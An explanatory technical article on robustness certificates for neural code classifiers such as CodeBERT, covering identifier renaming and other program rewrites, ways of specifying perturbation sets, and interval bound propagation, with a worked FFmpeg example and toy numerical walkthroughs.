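# Certified robustness of code models to renamings and rewrites of programs

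## What a robustness certificate for a code model claims

A code model is a neural network that takes program code as input. Some code models write programs, but the work on certificates mostly concerns models that classify them. In defect detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a bug. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. In function classification, it predicts which of several known tasks a program performs. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large body of code, such as CodeBERT, and train it further on labelled examples of one task.

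A code model's prediction can depend on details that don't affect what a program does. For example, renaming a parameter throughout a C function doesn't change the function's behavior, but it changes the text that the model processes. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular program, no combination of changes from a stated set can alter the model's prediction.

### A function with two renamed parameters

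*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video library. The C function `av_fft_init` has two parameters, `nbits` and `inverse`. It allocates memory for a data structure, passes the structure and both parameters to an initialisation routine, frees the memory if that routine fails, and returns a pointer to the structure. CodeBERT classifies the function as defective. If `nbits` and `inverse` are renamed throughout to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, CodeBERT classifies the function as free of defects, even though its behaviour is unchanged.

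The bug is real, but it does not seem to be the one that Han and colleagues describe. They write that the function may return a dangling pointer, the address of memory that has already been freed. But `av_freep`, which frees the memory here, also sets the pointer to NULL, according to the documentation in Niedermayer (2014), in *avutil/mem*, so the caller gets NULL. FFmpeg's developers fixed a different problem. George (2013), in *lavc/avfft*, added one letter to the function, replacing `av_malloc` with `av_mallocz`, which fills the new memory with zeros, to prevent an invalid free when initialisation fails. The label "defective" is correct on either account, and the renaming does not affect it.

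Such failures are common when someone searches for them. Han and colleagues tested an undefended CodeBERT against two attacks that rename identifiers. On defect detection, the attacks had success rates of 36.12% and 46.80%.

### The formal claim

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model predicts on program $x$, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, which contains every version of $x$ that the allowed changes can produce, including $x$ itself. A certificate for $x$ is a proof that

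$$F(z) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in S(x).$$

Suppose the allowed change is to rename the two parameters of `av_fft_init` to two different names from a list of 1,000. That makes 1,000 × 999 pairs, so $S(x)$ contains about a million programs, and a certificate would cover all of them. It would not cover a name missing from the list, a new name for the local variable `s`, or a rewritten `if` statement.

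A stricter definition is common in the literature. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), which deals with English text, requires $F(z) = y$ for every $z$ in $S(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. Because $x$ is itself in $S(x)$, the prediction must be correct as well as stable. This definition suits a test set, where the labels are known. Someone who runs a defect detector on new code has no label to compare with, and so can obtain only the weaker guarantee that the prediction is stable.

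To prove either version, one works with the scores behind the prediction. A classifier computes a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey centred on image classifiers, express certification as a minimisation problem. With $y$ now standing for the class to be certified, the prediction cannot change if

$$\min_{z \in S(x)} \big( f_{y}(z) - f_{y'}(z) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } y'.$$

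A certificate requires only a proven positive lower bound on the worst-case margin, not its exact value. If the true worst-case margin is 0.8, a method that can prove it is at least 0.3 yields a certificate, while a method that can only prove it is at least −2 does not, even though the model is equally stable in both cases.

### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

An attack searches $S(x)$ for a program on which the prediction changes. Finding one proves that the prediction is not robust over $S(x)$, as the names `mp3` and `CPUArchState` do for `av_fft_init`. If the search fails, either $S(x)$ contains no such program or the search missed it.

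An attack can easily miss variants that a model gets wrong. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) compared an attack with an exhaustive check on sentences from film reviews. The allowed changes were typing errors, with at most one character inserted and one replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. The attack, HotFlip, uses the network's gradients to guess which edits will do the most damage. A model trained to resist HotFlip classified 70.4% of the sentences correctly under that attack, but only 33.4% correctly under every allowed variant. More than half of the sentences that survived the attack therefore had a variant that the model misclassified. The proportion was about the same for a normally trained model, where the two figures were 51.0% and 24.4%.

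Testing a model on every variant of an input can prove that it is robust to those variants, but this is rarely feasible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let similar words replace each word of a film review, and the median review then had 10³¹ variants. For programs, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that a function with $n$ arguments has roughly $V^n$ renamings, where $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary, easily in the thousands. With a vocabulary of 5,000, a function with five arguments has about 3 × 10¹⁸ versions.

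### Sound, complete and probabilistic methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can be changed. It is complete if it refuses a certificate only when a prediction-changing variant exists. A method with both properties would decide every case correctly. Li and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so every known algorithm that solves it can become impractically slow as the network grows. The search can be even harder for programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging sequence of program transformations is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE contains all of NP.

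Certification methods usually keep soundness and give up completeness, so they output either "certified" or "don't know". Jia and colleagues note that a model may be robust on an input even when they cannot prove it with their bound, so "don't know" is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the model.

Soundness can be absolute or statistical. A deterministic method never issues a false certificate, while a probabilistic method may issue one with a small probability $\alpha$ that the user fixes in advance. This error comes from the method's random sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill. Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so if the method's statistics are right, one should expect at most about one false certificate among 1,000 programs whose predictions can be changed.

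The difference between deterministic and probabilistic guarantees matters when comparing published figures. Zhang and colleagues (2021) certified film reviews against up to two synonym substitutions, using their own deterministic method, ARC, and SAFER, a probabilistic method with a 1% error level. ARC reached a certified accuracy of 79.6% and SAFER 86.7%. Zhang and colleagues decline to rank the two because SAFER's guarantee is only statistical.

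Some systems can also abstain, which can mean either that the model declines to predict or that the certification procedure declines to report a result. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite work by Bielik and Vechev that trains code models with the option not to predict. The procedure of Han and colleagues declines to report a result whenever the model's majority vote differs from the correct label, a check that requires a test set with known labels. Both kinds of abstention have to count against certified accuracy, because otherwise a system that abstained on every input would score perfectly.

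### Certified, exhaustive and attack accuracy

Researchers summarise a model's robustness over a test set with three different percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method produces a certificate. Exhaustive accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly on every member of the perturbation set. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

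$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, F(z) = y_i \text{ for all } z \in S(x_i) \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Attack accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has done its search. The three always come in the same order:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \exhaustive \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack accuracy}.$$

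Certified accuracy never exceeds exhaustive accuracy, which never exceeds attack accuracy. The first inequality follows from soundness, because an input with a correct prediction and a valid certificate would also pass the exhaustive check. The second holds because an attack tries only some members of $S(x)$, and an input that passes on every member also passes on the ones the attack tries. Both inequalities assume the same test inputs and perturbation set. An attack that makes changes outside $S(x)$ can push accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting any certificate. If the certification method is probabilistic, the first inequality holds only up to the method's error rate.

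The gaps can be very large. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured all three on film-review sentences, allowing up to two stop words (such as "the" or "to") to be deleted and up to two words to be replaced with synonyms. The model was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The figures are percentages of the test set.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Exhaustive | Attack (HotFlip) |
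|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| With ARC's bounds | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 77.8 |

For the normally trained model, the certified figure greatly understates robustness. The model withstood every allowed change on 68.9% of the sentences, but the method could prove this for only 4.6%. Training with the bounds made the model somewhat more robust, raising exhaustive accuracy by 8.1 points, and much easier to certify. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.1 points.

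Ordinary accuracy on renamed programs is no substitute for any of the three, because gains on some inputs can hide losses on others. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports an experiment with models that write checks for hardware designs, which is a generation task rather than classification. Neutral names raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 9.8 points, yet 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right became wrong.

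### What a certificate leaves open

A stable prediction can still be wrong. In Han and colleagues' defect-detection test, CodeBERT classified only 61.86% of the functions correctly before any attack. Proving its prediction stable on a function it misclassified would guarantee that it also misclassifies that function under every allowed renaming.

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the extreme case, a classifier that outputs the same class for every input. It is perfectly robust but has no predictive power. Its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs in that class, so a defect detector's certified accuracy means little unless you know what share of the test functions are defective.

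A model can also be too stable. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that image classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. The FFmpeg repair shows how easily this could happen with code. If the perturbation set allowed one extra letter in any name, it would contain both the `av_malloc` and `av_mallocz` versions. A certificate would then guarantee the same prediction for the faulty function and the repaired one, so the model would be wrong about one of them.

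A certificate on the label also does not cover the reasons a model gives for it. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that language models often support correct verdicts about vulnerabilities with flawed reasoning. The word "certificate" has other uses in work on code. In *GenOS* (2026), it refers to a bound on how much the probability of an outcome can shift when someone replaces part of a code-generation workflow. This is different from claiming that a model's prediction stays the same when a program is edited.

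### From images to text to source code

Most of the methods began with image classifiers, where the allowed change is a small adjustment to the pixels. Brightness varies continuously, so a lower and an upper limit for each pixel are a natural way to describe the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues adapted this approach to text in 2019, replacing the pixel ranges with ranges that contain the numerical representations of all permitted substitute words.

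Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that code has no counterpart to a change too small for a person to notice, so they count a change as harmless if the altered program behaves as the original did. They trained models on Java and Python to withstand such changes and measured improved robustness against attacks, but offered no certificates. Proofs for source code came much later, and there are very few of them. Han and colleagues' 2026 method, ENBECOME, takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on copies of a program with randomly altered names. They describe it as the first to establish certified robustness for neural code models, though its certificates cover only changes to identifiers.

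## Writing down the allowed program changes

A certificate covers only the programs in the perturbation set, so the first step is to define that set precisely enough for a computer to check whether a given program belongs to it. Researchers do this by listing particular changes and limiting how often each may occur. They cannot define the set as every program that behaves the same as the original, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same.

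There are two main ways to write such a list. One is a set of search-and-replace rules, which comes from work on English text. The other is a sequence of program transformations, which comes from work on attacking and training code models rather than certifying them.

### Match, replace and limit

Zhang and colleagues introduced a small specification language in 2020 for A3T, their method of training robust text classifiers. A specification is a set of transformations, each with a limit:

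$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}, \qquad T_i = (\varphi_i, f_i).$$

The match function $\varphi_i$ identifies the pieces of the input that transformation $T_i$ may change, and the replace function $f_i$ gives the permitted replacements for each piece. $T_i$ may be applied at most $\delta_i$ times. The set $S(x)$ contains every result of swapping non-overlapping matching pieces of $x$ for permitted replacements within these limits. It includes $x$ itself, because the number of swaps can be zero.

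One example starts from the sentence "This house is nice". The first transformation replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", the second swaps two adjacent vowels, and each may apply at most once. The only adjacent vowels are in "house", which can become "huose". With two choices for "house" and three for "nice", the set has six sentences. It excludes "This house is plaesant" because the vowels "ea" appear only after the first replacement, and both transformations match only text in the original sentence.

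The same language can describe some changes to code. Treat a C program as a sequence of tokens, the names, numbers, operators and brackets that a compiler works with, and let `v` stand for any variable:

| Transformation | Match | Replace with | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | `; v ++ )` | `; v += 1 )` | 1 |
| Comparison | `if ( v > 0 )` | `if ( 0 < v )` | 1 |

Applied to `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) if (k > 0) k -= a[i];`, this specification gives four programs that all do the same thing. The extra tokens in the first pattern restrict the swap to the last part of a `for` header, where nothing uses the expression's value. In `a[i++]`, the swap would make the program read a different array element, because `i++` evaluates to the old value of `i` and `i += 1` to the new one.

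Zhang and colleagues reused the language in 2021 for ARC, where each rule matches a fixed number of tokens and replaces them with a fixed number. The increment rule, for example, turns four tokens into five.

### Why renaming needs its own definition

Renaming is hard to express as search and replace because a rule can replace some occurrences of a name and leave others unchanged. The parameter `nbits` appears twice in `av_fft_init`, once in the parameter list and once in a call. A rule that replaces `nbits` with `mp3` up to twice therefore gives four versions of the function. The original and the version with both occurrences replaced are valid. The other two declare one name and use another, so they do not compile.

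The problem grows with the number of candidate names. With 1,000 candidates, each of the two occurrences can keep its name or take a new one, which makes 1,001² = 1,002,001 versions. Only 1,001 of them use the same name in both places.

This happens because the language chooses a replacement for each match independently. In principle, a match function could accept the whole program and a replace function could return every valid renaming. But Zhang and colleagues use regular expressions as match functions, and a regular expression cannot determine which variable a name refers to. A whole-program match would also overlap with every other match, so the renaming could not be combined with any other change.

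It is simpler to define renaming directly. Han and colleagues mark which positions in a program hold identifiers and require every change to an identifier to apply to all its occurrences. A full definition needs a few more conditions. Take a function whose identifiers all have different names, and a list of candidate names. A renaming $\rho$ gives each identifier either its present name or one from the list. It is valid if

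- no two identifiers end up with the same name,
- every new name is legal in the programming language and is not a keyword, and
- no new name already belongs to something else that the function uses.

The perturbation set for up to $d$ renamings is then

$$S_d(x) = \{\rho(x) : \rho \text{ is valid and changes at most } d \text{ identifiers}\},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the program with every occurrence of each identifier renamed. An occurrence here means a use of the same variable, not merely the same spelling. If a function has a parameter `nbits` and also uses a field `s->nbits`, renaming the parameter must leave the field alone.

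In `av_fft_init`, renaming `nbits` to `inverse` would create two parameters with the same name, and renaming it to `int` would be a syntax error. Renaming it to `ff_fft_init`, the routine that the function calls, would make the function try to call an integer. A compiler catches all three mistakes. But if a local variable takes the name of a global variable of the same type that the function also reads, the program still compiles, and the function reads the local variable where it should read the global one.

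Researchers enforce these conditions in different ways. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, rename Java variables to `var` followed by a number not yet used in the same scope. Ramakrishnan and colleagues require different blanks to be filled with different names. Han and colleagues insert, replace or delete random characters in a name, and argue that this cannot break the syntax because it changes only identifiers. The conditions still need checking, though, because inserting an "o" after the variable `d` gives the keyword `do`, and deleting the only character of `d` leaves no name.

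One also has to decide which names may change. In `av_fft_init`, only `nbits`, `inverse` and the local variable `s` can be renamed without changing code outside the function. Other code calls the function by its name, and names such as `av_malloc` are defined elsewhere.

### Counting the renamings

Suppose a function has seven identifiers and there are 1,000 candidate names, none of them already in use. One identifier can be renamed in 7 × 1,000 ways. There are 21 ways to choose two of the seven, and 1,000 × 1,000 ways to name each pair. With the original program, up to two renamings give

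$$1 + 7{,}000 + 21{,}000{,}000 = 21{,}007{,}001$$

programs. In general, with $n$ identifiers and $m$ candidate names, up to $d$ renamings give

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j} m^j.$$

This formula slightly overcounts, because it lets two identifiers take the same new name. Removing the 21,000 programs where that happens leaves 20,986,001.

Allowing up to three renamings gives about 35 billion programs, and renaming all seven gives about 10²¹. At 1,000 programs per second, a model would take just under six hours to classify every version of a single function with up to two renamings, and about 32 billion years to classify every version with all seven renamed. Exhaustive checking can still test a certification method on a handful of functions if the limit on renamings is small.

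The sets of allowed changes to text vary just as widely in size. Zhang and colleagues report that deleting up to four stop words and replacing two words with synonyms gives at most 68,002 variants of a 56-word text. Deleting up to four characters and replacing one gives more than 20 billion variants of a 300-character text.

### Transformations applied one after another

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define the allowed changes to code as a sequence of steps. They treat a program as a syntax tree, a data structure that shows how its statements and expressions nest. A transformation $t$ takes a program and a parameter $r$, such as a new variable name, and returns another program. Their *k-adversary* is an imagined opponent who picks $k$ transformations and their parameters to do the most damage to the model's prediction. The resulting program is

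$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \dots\, t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)) \dots).$$

The perturbation set contains $q(x)$ for every possible sequence $q$. Adding a transformation that does nothing allows up to $k$ changes rather than exactly $k$.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues built eight transformations for Java and Python. They tested each one separately on two models that predict a Java method's name from its body, and used gradients to choose the most damaging name or string. The seq2seq model takes the program as a series of word pieces, while code2seq takes paths through its syntax tree. The table gives the fall in F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words in the predicted name match those in the real one. Before any attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4.

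| Transformation | What it changes | Fall for seq2seq | Fall for code2seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap in try/catch | Puts the whole body in a block that catches exceptions and passes them on | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Add dead code | Adds a variable declaration that never runs | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Insert print statement | Prints a chosen string at the start or end | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Rename field | Renames one field of the object | 5.4 | 2.0 |
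| Rename parameter | Renames one parameter | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Rename local variable | Renames one local variable | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Replace true or false | Writes the value as an equivalent comparison of strings | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unroll while loop | Copies the loop body out once | 0.0 | 0.4 |

For both models, the most damaging transformation added code rather than renaming anything. These results come from attacks on a name-prediction task, so they may not carry over to defect detection. Still, they suggest that a certificate that covers only renamings could leave out the most damaging changes.

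Applying changes in sequence, rather than all at once to the original, lets a later change alter what an earlier one produced. For example, "nice" could become "pleasant" and then "plaesant". The order can also matter, because adding a print statement and then a try/catch block puts the print statement inside the block, while the opposite order leaves it outside.

Neither approach always gives the larger set. For example, a simultaneous renaming can swap the names `nbits` and `inverse` with two changes. A sequence needs three, because one parameter has to take a temporary name to avoid a clash, so its set for $k = 2$ doesn't include the swap.

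Sequences of transformations are also harder to enumerate. Choosing five steps from eight transformations gives 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, not counting the choices of names and strings. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could not feasibly try them all, so their five-step attack samples ten sequences. A certificate would have to cover every sequence with every choice of name or string.

### Rewrites with no natural limit

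A function has a fixed number of identifiers, so a finite list of names allows only finitely many renamings. Dead code insertion and loop unrolling have no such limit, because one can always add another line or unroll a loop again. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, note that a program can have infinitely many valid modifications. They tested their models on 1,300 modifications of each sample, which can only be a small part of such a set.

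The set is finite only if we fix what can be inserted, where, and how often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single template for dead code, `if (false) { int <name> = 0; }`, and put it at the start or end of the method. With 1,000 possible names and one insertion, this gives 2,000 new programs. These limits are based on convenience, not on what an attacker could write. A certificate for this template would not cover an unused function call, or the same declaration in the middle of the method.

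### Who guarantees that behaviour stays the same

A certificate does not prove that the programs in $S(x)$ behave alike. That depends on the transformations, and published transformations are often wrong.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used a total of 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations. They took 39 of these from four publications, applied them to C and C++ functions, checked up to 20 results for each by hand, and found that 23 changed what the code did. In one case, a renaming tool did not handle assembly code inside a C function. In another, a transformation moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, which left the variable undefined in the second.

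Some of this may come from using the transformations outside their original setting, since several were written for whole files rather than single functions. But a perturbation set has to be correct for the programs someone wants to certify. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 transformations that passed are not proven correct either, and they call for a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness.

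Such a proof would have to include side conditions. Rabin and colleagues swap two statements only if neither depends on the other, and when they flip a boolean variable they adjust every use of it. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop usually means moving the increment to the end of the body, where a `continue` statement would skip it. Java rejects any statement placed directly after a `return`, so adding code at the end of a method works only for some methods.

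Whether a change preserves behaviour also depends on what counts as behaviour. Adding a print statement changes the program's output but not the method's return value, so it preserves behaviour only if output doesn't count. Renaming a field inside one method is safe only if the field is also renamed in the rest of the class.

Preserving behaviour is not always the right requirement. Bielik and Vechev distinguish it from preserving the label, the correct answer to the task. Their models predict the types of expressions in a program. Changing the constant 16 to 8 alters what the program computes, but both are numbers, so the correct type stays the same. The same edit could introduce a bug, which would change the correct answer for a defect detector. Conversely, a rewrite can preserve behaviour but remove the author's style, which matters when a model identifies who wrote the code.

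### Units of distance

A limit on how much a program may change needs a unit, and the same edit can be small in one unit and large in another. The table gives the sizes of two edits to `av_fft_init`. The first renames `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, and the second inserts the dead code `if (0) { int v = 0; }`.

| Unit | Renaming both parameters | Inserting dead code | What the unit leaves out |
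|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers renamed | 2 | Not covered | How often each name occurs and how different the new name is |
| Tokens replaced | 4 | Not covered | Any change of length, and whether the replacements are consistent |
| Tokens inserted, deleted or replaced | 4 | 11 | Whether the result compiles or behaves the same |
| Characters inserted, deleted or replaced | 30 | 21 | The same, and the fact that long names cost more to change |
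| Transformations applied | 2 | 1 | How much each transformation changes |

Counting identifiers suits renaming best because it treats a variable with two occurrences the same as one with fifty, although the two can be very different for the model. Renaming a single variable changes the input in several places at once, which *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) lists as an advantage for the attacker. Han and colleagues count identifiers but define no list of candidate names, so even one renaming allows an unlimited choice of new names.

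Edit-distance certificates count inserted, deleted and replaced tokens, so they can cover dead code as well as renaming. But renaming a variable that occurs fifty times uses up fifty edits. The count also depends on how the code is split into tokens. Models such as CodeBERT split long names into pieces, so replacing `inverse` with `CPUArchState` can lengthen the model's input even though a C compiler treats each name as one token.

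Counting transformations measures all kinds of rewrite on one scale, but one transformation can add a single line or wrap an entire method. A limit of two transformations therefore gives little idea of how different the programs can look.

### Sets that are too small or too large

A perturbation set is too small if it leaves out harmless changes that will occur in use. The list of names may be too short, or the set may allow each kind of change alone but not in combination. The certificates are still valid, and the gap shows only when someone tests certified programs with changes from outside the set. There is reason to expect failures in such a test, because the 16 transformations that passed Hort and colleagues' check changed the predictions of two defect detectors in 49% of cases.

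If the set is too large, it contains programs that do not compile or that behave differently from the original. This can lower certified accuracy, because the method cannot issue a certificate if the prediction changes on a broken program, even if it is stable on every valid one. Anyone who finds a variant that changes the prediction should therefore compile it and run its tests before concluding that the model is at fault. It is more dangerous when the prediction does not change, because the certificate then guarantees the same answer for programs that need different ones, as with `av_malloc` and `av_mallocz`.

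It sometimes makes sense to use a set that is deliberately too large. The 1,002,001 versions of `av_fft_init` in which each occurrence of `nbits` is replaced independently include all 1,001 consistent ones. A certificate for the larger set therefore also covers the smaller one, and the larger set may be easier to handle because each token varies separately. The drawback is that some robust programs will not get a certificate.

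This works only if the limit on replaced tokens is high enough. The variable `s` occurs six times in `av_fft_init`. If the specification allows 1,000 new names but at most two replaced tokens, it produces 15,006,000 versions with one or two occurrences of `s` renamed. None of them compiles, and none renames all six occurrences.

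## Bounding the output over every renaming with intervals

Once the perturbation set is fixed, interval bound propagation can find a lower bound on the worst-case margin by running the network on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. For `av_fft_init` with 1,000 candidate names, the method would replace about a million predictions.

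Han and colleagues' code-model certificates do not use intervals, so we have to use the arithmetic and small invented examples to work out how well intervals would handle renaming.

### From candidate names to a box

A network cannot do arithmetic on a name, so it first looks up the name's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Suppose a toy model uses two numbers per name, and the parameter `nbits` may keep its name or be renamed `size` or `mp3`.

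| Name | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| `nbits` | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| `size` | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| `mp3` | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Jia and colleagues enclose the embeddings of all permitted words in the smallest possible box. If $C$ is the set of permitted names and $e(n)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of name $n$, the box has the limits

$$\ell_j = \min_{n \in C} e(n)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{n \in C} e(n)_j.$$

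Here the first number lies in [−0.2, 0.4] and the second in [0.2, 0.6].

In a full program, every position that holds a renameable identifier gets a box, and every other token keeps its exact embedding. The boxes vary independently, so they also cover inconsistent renamings and programs in which every identifier changes at once. Allowing at most two renamings therefore does not make the boxes smaller. For this reason, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) encloses the embeddings of English text in a tighter shape than a plain box.

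The method also needs a finite list of names that all have the same number of tokens. With CodeBERT, a box cannot cover a swap between a one-token name and a three-token name.

### Passing the box through the network

Many networks alternate between affine steps, which compute weighted sums and add constants, and activation functions, which transform each result separately. For an affine step $Wx + b$, Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. The new centre and radius are

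$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A negative weight flips a range but does not make it narrower.

Let the toy network compute $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ from the two numbers in the embedding. The box has centre (0.1, 0.4) and radii (0.3, 0.2). So $z_1$ has centre 0.6 and radius 0.8, which gives [−0.2, 1.4], and $z_2$ has centre −0.3 and radius 0.5, which gives [−0.8, 0.2].

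Most activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to the two ends of the input range gives the two ends of the output range. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. Here its outputs are $h_1$ in [0, 1.4] and $h_2$ in [0, 0.2].

Some networks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. LSTMs do this to control what is kept in memory. Jia and colleagues point out that the extreme values of a product occur at the ends of the two ranges, so one computes the four products of the endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 1] and [−3, −2], the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result is [−3, 3].

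Each rule gives a range that contains every value the step can produce. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that chaining such steps preserves this property, so the final bounds are sound. This assumes exact arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that floating-point rounding makes some verification tools unsound, and that an attacker can exploit this to fool them. A careful implementation would round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

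### The margin test

Suppose the toy network ends with one score for "defective" and one for "free of defects":

$$f_D = 0.5h_1 - h_2 + 0.6, \qquad f_C = 0.5h_1 + h_2.$$

Interval arithmetic bounds $f_D$ to [0.4, 1.3] and $f_C$ to [0, 0.9]. Certifying "defective" requires the lowest possible $f_D$ to exceed the highest possible $f_C$. The difference is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so there is no certificate.

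Gowal and colleagues get a better bound by subtracting the scores before applying the intervals. The term $0.5h_1$ then cancels:

$$f_D - f_C = 0.6 - 2h_2 \ge 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.2.$$

The margin is positive over the whole box, so the prediction is certified for all three names. With more than two classes, one repeats the test for every other class.

The improvement takes almost no extra computation. The first bound was too loose because it computed each score's range separately, combining the lowest $h_1$ in one score with the highest $h_1$ in the other, even though a higher $h_1$ raises both scores equally.

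### Points that match no name

The bound of 0.2 is still lower than it needs to be. The true margins are 0.6 for `nbits`, 0.4 for `size` and 0.6 for `mp3`. The bound comes from the corner (0.4, 0.2), which combines the first number of `size` with the second number of `mp3` and is not the embedding of any name.

Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. A box in 300 dimensions has about 10⁹⁰ corners, and 1,000 candidate names can occupy at most 1,000 of them. The box is likely to be looser for renaming than for synonyms. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that similar words tend to have similar embeddings, which keeps the box small, and that the box can become arbitrarily loose if they don't. A programmer can rename `nbits` to something unrelated, so a useful list of names would probably produce wide boxes.

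One remedy is to draw the box later in the network. Jia and colleagues first pass each word's embedding through a trained layer, then draw the box around the outputs, which training can shape to fit a box more closely. Huang and colleagues pass every permitted variant through the network's first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each output. In the toy network, this lowers the maximum of $h_2$ from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the margin bound to 0.4, the exact worst case, but it requires running the first layer once per name.

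### The same variable in two places

In the word substitutions of Jia and colleagues, each word can change independently, so separate boxes suit the problem. Renaming changes all of a variable's occurrences together, and separate boxes can lose a lot of precision because they ignore this link.

As an invented example, let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of one variable at two places in a program. Each is a single number in [−1, 1], and the margin is

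$$m = 0.3 + a - b.$$

A model might compute such a difference to check whether the variable that a program frees is the one it allocated earlier. Both places hold the same name, so $a = b$ and the margin is always 0.3. The prediction is perfectly robust to renaming. Intervals give

$$[0.3 - 1 - 1,\; 0.3 + 1 + 1] = [-1.7,\, 2.3],$$

so they certify nothing. They would succeed only if the embeddings of all the candidate names lay within a range narrower than 0.3.

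More occurrences make this worse. If a variable appears several times with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the true effect of its name on the score depends on $|\sum_i w_i|$, while the interval calculation uses $\sum_i |w_i|$. If the six occurrences of `s` in `av_fft_init` had three weights of +1 and three of −1, the margin would still be exactly 0.3, but the interval would be [−5.7, 6.3].

There are two faults here, and they need different repairs. The value −1.7 requires $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, which gives one variable two different names. The boxes include such invalid programs, and the model's margin on one of them could actually be −1.7, so a more precise propagation method cannot help while the two inputs vary independently.

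The other fault is in the propagation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of a network that computes $x + (-x)$. The answer is always 0, but for $x$ in [0, 1] intervals give [−1, 1], because they do not record that both terms come from the same $x$. Specialists call this the dependency problem.

It also arises when no input appears twice. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the example of a toy steering network with inputs $x$ in [4, 6] and $y$ in [1, 5]. The network computes $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$ and subtracts the second from the first. The true output is $x + 2y$, which lies in [6, 16], but intervals give [0, 22]. To reach 22, $x$ would have to be 6 in one neuron and 4 in the other.

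In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) explain that the ranges get looser with depth, because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the one before.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether a better network could avoid the problem. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a result that, for any robust network, intervals can prove the robustness of some nearly identical network, though that network may have to be exponentially large. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that intervals fail entirely on some tasks. For example, take nine points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly against shifts of up to 0.5, but intervals cannot prove this for any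 such network. These theorems concern continuous ranges of numbers, so they do not directly limit what one can prove about a finite list of names.

### One node per variable

Some code models take a graph as input instead of a sequence of tokens. The graph can give each variable a single node, linked to every place the program uses it. The name then enters the network only once, so the perturbation set no longer includes inconsistent renamings.

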